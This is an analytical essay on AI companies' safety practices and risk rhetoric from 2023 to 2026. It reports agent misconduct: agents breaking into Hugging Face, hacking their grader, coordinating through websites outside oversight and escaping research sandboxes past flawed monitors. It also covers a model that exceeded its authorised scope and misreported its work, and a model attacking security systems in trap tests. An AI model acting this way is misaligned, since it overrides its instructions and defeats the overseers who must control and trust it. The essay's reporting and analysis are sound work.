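OpenAI gave safety testers about six months with GPT‑4 before releasing it in March 2023. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that, two years later, some testers had only days with a new model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester from the same report as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". The story broke on 11 April 2025, four weeks after Lehane's letter to the White House, so OpenAI's conduct seemed to be following its change in language.

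But OpenAI's testing periods had already fallen well below six months while Biden was president. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT‑4o for catastrophic risks into one week that spring. For the o1 models, OpenAI gave outside experts access for about six weeks, from early August to mid-September 2024, and let them test later versions from October.

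OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its tests more efficient. When another journalist asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly revised safety framework, which doesn't set a minimum testing period. Automation is a reasonable answer for some tests, since software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but it is less convincing for the work of experts who look for unforeseen dangers. A person who had tested GPT‑4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work.

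This is weak evidence about how thorough the tests were, because it comes mostly from anonymous testers and because fifty people with good software may find more in a week than five people would in a month.

Outsiders also seem to examine more than they used to. In 2024 the experts who tested o1 used an ordinary interface for sending a model questions. In 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies how to control AI systems, looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One flaw they found could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

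### More companies give the government access

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. NIST planned to work with the British institute to suggest ways the companies could make the models safer.

The institute kept both agreements after it was renamed, but on new terms. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that NIST had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies the earlier partners as Anthropic and OpenAI. The new agreements raised the number of companies from two to five, and Meta was not one of the five.

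By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The new agreements also allow tests in classified environments.

Research on safety risks was a stated purpose of the 2024 agreements, but NIST did not use the word "safety" in its 2026 announcement. It wrote instead about sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements, and helping the government understand AI capabilities and international competition. The agreements are the clearest case of safety vocabulary disappearing while a practice that safety advocates had wanted became more common.

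There is strong evidence that the agreements exist, but much less about what they achieve. NIST did not list the 40 evaluations, and CAISI later said nothing about particular models, so the public cannot tell whether a government test has ever delayed a release or changed a model.

### Late and missing system cards

Release dates are public, so readers can easily check whether a company published its safety report on time. The table lists some prominent launches.

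| Model | Release | System card or model card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 12 weeks |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 3 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| GPT‑4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | No card |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | None |
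| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 6 weeks |
| GPT‑6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None |

Google said it had released the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card because that version was experimental. That is a poor excuse, because the public was already using it and Google was advertising it as its most intelligent model. When Google published the card, outside experts complained that it included little detail about tests for dangerous capabilities.

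OpenAI said that GPT‑4.1 did not need a system card because it was not a frontier model. This is easier to defend, since the White House pledge on public reports covered only models more powerful than those already available. OpenAI published some safety results for GPT‑4.1 a month later, when it added the model to ChatGPT. But this reasoning lets a company choose when to report, because the company decides which of its models count as frontier models.

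In spring 2025, three cards were late or missing within about ten weeks. Pressure to launch quickly explains this at least as well as the change of administration does, since the longest delay in the table was in 2024 and Anthropic published on time in 2025.

Disclosure at OpenAI was better in 2026. It published a safety overview the day it launched GPT‑6 Astra, and it keeps a dated list of changes to the system card (OpenAI, 2026). On 22 September, for example, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix. The press was reporting the ratings in GPT‑6.2's system card by the morning after its November launch.

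California's SB 53 may be partly responsible for the improvement. The law requires large developers to publish a framework, and also a report when they release a new frontier model, so a delay like Google's or xAI's could now lead to a fine. A prompt report may still have little detail, and the dates in the table don't show what each card contains.

### Safety teams

The best-known departures from OpenAI's safety staff happened before the wording changed. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after promising the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, left after disagreeing with the leadership. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites his complaint that safety had taken a back seat to products. In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded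 its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI.

OpenAI's later record is mixed. In about February 2025 it put Sandhini Agarwal in charge of its Safety Advisory Group, but outsiders learned of this only in April. In February 2026 it disbanded the Mission Alignment team, a small group created in September 2024. That month it also hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic, after advertising the post in December. The post matters more than the team did because its holder is responsible for the tests and safeguards in OpenAI's framework.

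Changes in teams are poor evidence about safety work in general. A company can close a team and move its members to other safety jobs, or keep a team and take away its computing power. Nobody outside the companies has reliable figures for how many people work on safety or how much computing power they get. The dates do show that OpenAI's largest upheaval came while the company still emphasized safety in public, so that emphasis did not protect the people doing the work.

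### Stricter safeguards for more dangerous models

On 22 May 2025, three months after Vance's speech in Paris, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Software checks conversations as they happen and blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To protect the model weights, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them and requires a second person to approve some kinds of access. Anthropic adopted these protections because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, although it had not established this.

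OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a computer to carry out tasks. It treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Six weeks earlier, Lutnick had told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable" risks. Both companies applied a more cautious standard than the government's by acting on a risk they had not demonstrated.

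OpenAI released its first model with a High rating for hacking ability in February 2026. In August it announced that it could not rule out capability at the next level, Critical, in Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating. A model is rated Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal.

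OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a program that runs code inside web browsers. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

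Before release, OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and trained the model to refuse more requests. In a test with disguised requests for forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on other filters to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

OpenAI also set traps in which a model could attack the surrounding security system instead of solving a very hard task. With its cyber safeguards off, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran the tests itself, and a model that recognises a trap may behave better there than elsewhere. Still, the tests measured whether a model would act against instructions without a malicious user, the hazard OpenAI had left out of its letters to the White House.

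The Critical rating did not keep models from the public for long. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after declaring it Critical. On 17 November it launched GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol, both also rated Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Sol, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls the "go-to model for everyday work", came eleven weeks after the company's first Critical model. The rating describes what a model can do without safeguards, so whether releasing these models so quickly was reckless depends almost entirely on how well the safeguards work.

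### The pauses of 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then decided job by job what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued meanwhile.

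On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause covered more of its work. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some escaped by finding unknown software flaws, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI said in a statement that no agent had found a route that both was trivial to exploit and hid the agent's activity from the monitors. It fixed the flaws and resumed work on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security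 concerns*.

In late September, OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at reporting to users what kind of work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that its successor, GPT‑6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. By December 2026, OpenAI had also ended both training pauses.

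These are the strongest signs of restraint in the period. The companies compete fiercely for business customers, and OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation, so it had an obvious reason to keep training and to release GPT‑6.1 on time. No frontier developer is known to have stopped training for safety reasons in 2023 or 2024, when the companies' leaders were talking about human extinction.

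However, the pauses were short and partial, and both of OpenAI's followed security failures that would have been hard to ignore. Shelving the release showed more caution, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before customers had the model. But a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to shelve it too. The decision therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that worked well for customers.

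The evidence for the pauses also comes largely from OpenAI. Outsiders can see that a model has not been released, but they can't see how many computers were idle.

### What the scorecards add

The fullest study of the earlier period, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), measures how well companies kept eight commitments to the Biden White House. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models by attacking them. They looked for answers in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

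The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum all scored at least 60 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of them, including Meta, scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero. The scores therefore measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. They also stop three weeks before Trump took office, so they don't cover what the companies did under him. But they show that many companies were not visibly keeping their promises even when safety language was at its height.

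The Future of Life Institute's index is more useful for comparison because it has appeared several times. Seven experts graded nine companies for the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), using 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the results.

In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic kept the C+ it had received in December 2025, OpenAI slipped from C+ to C, and Google DeepMind stayed at C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from a D to an F. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives OpenAI's score as 2.28, just below the 2.3 that American schools usually count as a C+, so its lower grade means very little. xAI's fall is more serious because the reviewers found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team" there, and no procedure that connected the company's danger thresholds to its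 decisions about releasing models.

OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because it used a broader set of tests and worked with outside testers. This suggests that its tests had become wider in scope by mid-2026, though it doesn't refute the reports of rushed testing in 2025. Preparation for extreme risks was the industry's weakest area, with no company graded above C−. That was still slightly better than in December 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported only Ds and Fs.

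The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a replacement. The index used evidence only up to 3 June, so it did not cover the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic began weeks later.

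Companies' conduct matched their new language most closely on military work. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had once banned military uses but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. This fits the language of security, because a company that describes a foreign adversary as the main danger can present sales to its own country's armed forces as part of the solution. But OpenAI lifted its general ban on military use in January 2024, so conduct began to change before most of the language did.

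The panel may grade companies more harshly than other reviewers would because of its concern about extreme risks. One member, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 extinction statement, and the institute itself campaigns against such risks. Harsher marking would lower all the grades but would not easily explain why xAI's grade fell while Meta's ranking rose.

### Comparing companies whose models keep changing

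In all of these comparisons, the models of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2023, so stricter safeguards do not prove that a company has become more careful. OpenAI did not need Critical-level safeguards for GPT‑4, because GPT‑4 could not break into hardened systems. A company that kept the same rule for ten years would still add safeguards as its models crossed each new threshold.

Incidents can increase even when a company takes more care than before, because agents that can escape from a test environment cause more incidents than chatbots that cannot. Once a test becomes too easy for a model, as ExploitBench did for Astra, nobody can use it to compare that model with the next. No published indicator measures what matters most, which is whether safeguards have improved faster than the dangers they are meant to contain.

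In the table, an indicator moved "with" the wording if practice became laxer, or closer to the new security language, as the companies dropped safety vocabulary in early 2025. It moved "against" the wording if practice became stricter while that vocabulary was out of favour. It moved "independently" if the change started earlier or something other than the shift in wording explains it better.

| Indicator | Direction of change | Relation to the wording | Quality of the evidence |
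|---|---|---|---|
| Testing time at OpenAI | Shorter | Independently, since it was already falling in 2024 | Weak, mostly anonymous testers |
| Government access to models | Five companies instead of two, with a narrower purpose | Against | Good on access, poor on results |
| System cards | Several late or missing in 2025, prompt at OpenAI in 2026 | Independently, since delays began in 2024 and a law now requires reports | Good on dates, weaker on content |
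| Safety teams at OpenAI | Two dissolved in 2024 and one in 2026, and a senior post filled in 2026 | Independently | Weak, since staff numbers are secret |
| Safeguards against biological and cyber misuse | Stricter | Against, though more capable models triggered them | Good that they exist, moderate on how well they work |
| Military work | More | With, though it began in 2024 | Good |
| Pauses and shelved releases | More restraint in 2026 | Independently, after security failures and poor test results | Moderate, mostly the companies' own accounts |
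| Future of Life Institute grades, December 2024 to July 2026 | Higher for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, lower for xAI | Against for the first three, with for xAI | Moderate, since methods and reviewers changed |

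## Did catastrophic-risk language return in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined an attack nobody had told them to make. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

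Later that month, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during security tests, and it disclosed a fourth case on 9 September, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI's agents had also used more than ten websites to communicate without authorization and had turned a German site into a bulletin board for other agents. Company officials knew about the German site for weeks before the public did. Meta made similar disclosures, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

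These incidents sped up a return to catastrophic-risk language that had already begun. Anthropic was using this language again months before July, while OpenAI was still mocking it in April.

### Before the breach

In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* as a warning of "civilization-level damage". Anthropic went further on 4 June, in a post by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute. They wrote that recursive self-improvement might "increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems", as quoted in 6abc's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*. Fortune (2026) explains the term as AI systems designing, building and training their own successors without people driving each step. Clark and Favaro also complained that commercial and geopolitical rivalries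 were drowning out the technology's "existential-to-the-species aspects", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Anthropic had presented rivalry with China to the White House in March 2025 as a reason to stay ahead, but Clark and Favaro now presented it as part of the danger.

They supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported doubts about the warning.

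A week later Amodei published a policy essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (ypyl, 2026), he proposed compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models for cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and said a government should be able to block unsafe releases. This is close to his request to the Senate in 2023, and much firmer than Anthropic's request to the White House in March 2025. Some of the language of 2025 remained. The Decoder described the essay as "Cold War logic in AI clothing", because Amodei wanted democracies to use supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies.

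OpenAI moved later and less steadily. At a summit in India in February, Altman called for "something like the IAEA", the agency that inspects nuclear sites, and Lehane confirmed that OpenAI supported global regulation. Altman had already asked the Senate in 2023 to consider intergovernmental oversight, although Hindustan Times' interview with Lehane, *We endorse the need for global AI regulation*, treated the position as a departure for a big technology company. In the same interview, Lehane attacked a "dark, doomer" philosophy. TechRadar's *'This is not fun and games…'* reported that in April he was still complaining about "Doomers" and companies' predictions of "extreme things" that had not happened.

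OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, published on 2 June, mostly continues its 2025 lobbying. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI wanted a stronger CAISI and a "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then stop states from making their own. Accepting the main state rules as national ones was a real concession, since OpenAI had sought relief from such rules in 2025. OpenAI also wrote in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group".

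### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and reports 1,224 signatures. The signatories included Amodei, Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, but xAI was notably absent. By one count, they made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's, though these percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

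The signatories warned that AI development might speed up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They described this loss of control without mentioning terrorists, spies, Chinese rivals or any specific form of misuse, such as weapons. The companies' letters to the White House in March 2025 had instead described AI's risks in those terms.

The signatories' request was much more modest than their warning. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the signatories had the regulatory climate in mind. Zvi thought it had been essential to avoid the word "pause", because this let people sign without agreeing that it was time to act.

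Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, thought the letter was "softpedaling". He objected most to the words "To realize AI's potential", which in his view presented AI as a good thing that needed only a little extra care. He preferred the phrase "address emerging risks" but thought it was ambiguous. He argued that the public would take it to mean models that break into other companies, while many signatories were thinking of machines that replace humanity. Zvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. The individual comments that Zvi collected support Soares's suspicion about what signatories had in mind. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", and his colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated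 slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

Both leading companies endorsed the letter in different terms. Anthropic simply supported it and pointed to its June research. OpenAI wrote that progress might become so fast "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it, and offered to help develop the tools under U.S. government leadership. The next day, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

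According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had backed a letter a few days earlier that presented openly published models as the path to safety. That position is hard to combine with the call for a way to slow AI, because nobody can slow or recall a model once its weights are public. But employees signed one letter and companies the other, so the contrast is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

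### OpenAI asks for binding rules

On 9 September Lehane wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and that the country needed "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". He asked Congress to act before it adjourned in December. OpenAI wanted common testing standards, independent assessment, cybersecurity requirements and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates", which would require a model to be evaluated before release.

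Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) is right about the direction of the change, at least compared with 2025, when Altman told the Senate that a European-style system of prior approval would be "disastrous". OpenAI was now asking for a required check before release, which is a form of prior approval if the government can block the release. Compared with 2023, this looks less like a U-turn than a return to part of Altman's original request, which had also included a licence to develop a model.

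OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today" and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". It did not say who would decide whether it was safe. A few days earlier, it had reported that its researchers were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work (Fortune (2026)), so a good deal of automation was already happening.

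OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Governor Newsom signed two of them, on independent evaluation and audits, the same day. A company gives up very little by endorsing a bill on the day it is signed. OpenAI's promise to keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted matters more, because the company had spent 2025 asking Washington to override the states.

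### Amodei's essay and the replies

Three days after Lehane's post, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that the agents at Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them.

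Amodei listed loss of control first among the risks, before cyber attacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not explain the basis for that timeline, and the forecast depends on companies' security staying as weak as it was in July. But it is specific enough for readers to check, unlike the 2023 extinction statement.

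He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Competition law might forbid some of this without government help.
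- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

Amodei denied that he wanted to halt training. He also wrote that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. In July 2023, he had told senators that slower development might be "a necessary outcome" of proper standards. The two positions are compatible, since he could accept slower development as a side effect of good rules without making it a goal, but the essay does not mention that he had been willing to accept it.

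Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised the same access for evaluators. The next day he added that companies could begin without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law, as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also agreed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors but insisted that a handful of companies must not control the technology. Only Altman's reply contained a commitment that outsiders could later check.

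### Old words and new ones

In 2026, companies again used the phrase "loss of control" in documents addressed to policymakers, where it had been missing in 2025. Musk and others had used the phrase in their March 2023 letter, and governments had written about "issues of control" at Bletchley.

The word "extinction" did not return in the same way. Clark and Favaro's "existential-to-the-species" is the nearest equivalent, and Amodei's main example is an economic disaster. The 2026 warnings are therefore milder about the worst outcome than the one-sentence statement of 2023, but much more detailed about how things could go wrong. Companies had real incidents to describe by then, and the detail makes these warnings more useful to legislators.

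"Pace" is the most important new word. The 2023 letter called for a "pause", which a company either observes or doesn't, but almost any delay could count as pacing, so a company could claim to support it while training continuously. Amodei's evaluators are meant to partly solve this problem by verifying what companies do. They would still need a limit to check against, and neither Amodei nor Altman proposed a number.

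The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" is also unsettled. OpenAI denied that the "fully autonomous" kind was happening, and three days later Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen across the industry". They were probably describing the same facts. Amodei included AI that helps people build the next model, while OpenAI's denial covered only AI that builds it independently. A law that restricted "recursive self-improvement" without defining it could forbid most of what the companies now do, or none of it.

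Companies still used much of the security and leadership language of 2025 alongside the new terms. Amodei argued that pacing didn't have to sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". OpenAI wrote that America had to set credible standards at home "if it is going to lead internationally". The employees, too, addressed their request to the American government.

### The government's answer

Trump rejected pacing during a visit to Ireland, saying it would give China an advantage. According to Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" on 14 September and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Grech observed three days later that neither Altman nor Musk had since defended the position they had endorsed. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, does report an indirect reply from Altman,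 who suggested that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

Beijing was no more receptive to Amodei's proposal. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described it as an attempt to preserve "Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Amodei had made this interpretation plausible by promising American readers that pacing would keep the United States ahead.

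On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It fits on one page. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

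- internal controls that monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of models in training and in use, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways";
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

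The document the president signed contains the word "alignment", which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had used in its letter to his administration eighteen months earlier. The clause on hacking plainly describes what happened at Hugging Face, and it applies even without a hostile user. The other hazards the companies agreed to monitor, "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", are almost exactly the examples that Lutnick gave CAISI in June 2025.

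The accord does not limit the pace of development or set a capability threshold. The companies did not repeat the promise they made in Seoul in 2024 to stop if their controls failed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is also no common auditor or testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Mascellino, but nobody can enforce it. OpenAI signed it less than three weeks after writing that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. OpenAI could answer that a weak promise is better than none while Congress does nothing, and the signatories did concede that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Zuckerberg called the accord a "significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology.

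Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The administration had also taken some steps to examine the risks. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In October, he created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

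The table compares the hazards in the main texts.

| Text of 2026 | Main hazards | Loss of control | What stayed from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on self-improvement, June | AI that builds its own successors | Explicit | Geopolitical rivalry, now as an obstacle to safety |
| Employees' letter, July | Automated AI research | Explicit | An appeal for American leadership |
| OpenAI's call for rules, September | AI-accelerated AI development | Implied, in the condition that self-improvement must be safe | American leadership on standards |
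| Amodei's essay, September | Loss of control, cyber attacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption | Explicit | The American lead over authoritarian states |
| White House accord, September | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, models that hack | Partly, as unintended access to systems | The administration's list of security risks |

### Evidence, pressure or advantage?

OpenAI wrote that it had reconsidered the Californian bills "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". The dates support this explanation fairly well. Lehane complained about doomers in April, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Lehane asked for binding rules in September. Anthropic's warnings of January and June cannot have been responses to the July breach, but its own research on self-improvement could have prompted the June warning.

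The companies' efforts to adapt to the White House explain much of their wording in 2025 but do not explain the return of catastrophic-risk language in 2026 well. The same president was in office, and he was hostile to the message. A company that only wanted to please him would have kept quiet about loss of control, but OpenAI and Anthropic spoke about it.

The companies also had legislators and the public to worry about. On 3 September the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called the reports of agents cheating and hacking "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). TechRadar cited a Pew poll in which only 17 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on their country over the next twenty years. OpenAI had just had to admit that its agents had attacked another company,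 which made it hard to keep telling legislators that voluntary promises were working. This pressure explains the timing of its September post at least as well as a change of belief does.

Critics close to the White House argued that the companies wanted rules to protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. David Sacks had accused Anthropic of much the same thing in 2025. But the rules OpenAI asked for in September would do little to burden start-ups, because they would cover only the few companies with the most powerful models and would not restrict open ones. The accusation is more convincing when applied to open models in general. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful models with public weights, and both would gain if customers had fewer free alternatives.

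Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, focused on Anthropic's market position. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public, and an agreement to slow down together would tend to preserve its lead. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was sincere, but did not think the industry should police itself. His argument does not explain why Altman agreed, since a company in second place gains less from keeping the current ranking. Altman also said that a share offering in 2026 would be "ill-advised" given safety concerns, but OpenAI may have given up little by waiting. Its finance chief had told staff in August to expect an offering in 2027 at the earliest, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

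Self-interest is easiest to see in the details of the rules. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill with independent tests every six months and civil penalties, and OpenAI endorsed a version without them. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reported that Brockman was helping to fund a super PAC (a political group that can raise unlimited money) that was campaigning to override state AI laws. At the same time, OpenAI was promising to support such laws. Brockman's donations are his own, but a legislator weighing OpenAI's promise would have good reason to ask about them.

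By November Lehane was again warning about people who wanted to hold AI back. In *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that he had compared support for a moratorium on data centres to the 2002 vote for the Iraq war in a memo on the 2028 election. OpenAI can consistently oppose a moratorium and support pacing, because a ban on new data centres would hurt hospitals and small businesses that use AI as well as hinder the training of dangerous models. Politicians could also impose a moratorium without the companies' agreement, whereas the companies would help to design the pacing they endorsed in September.
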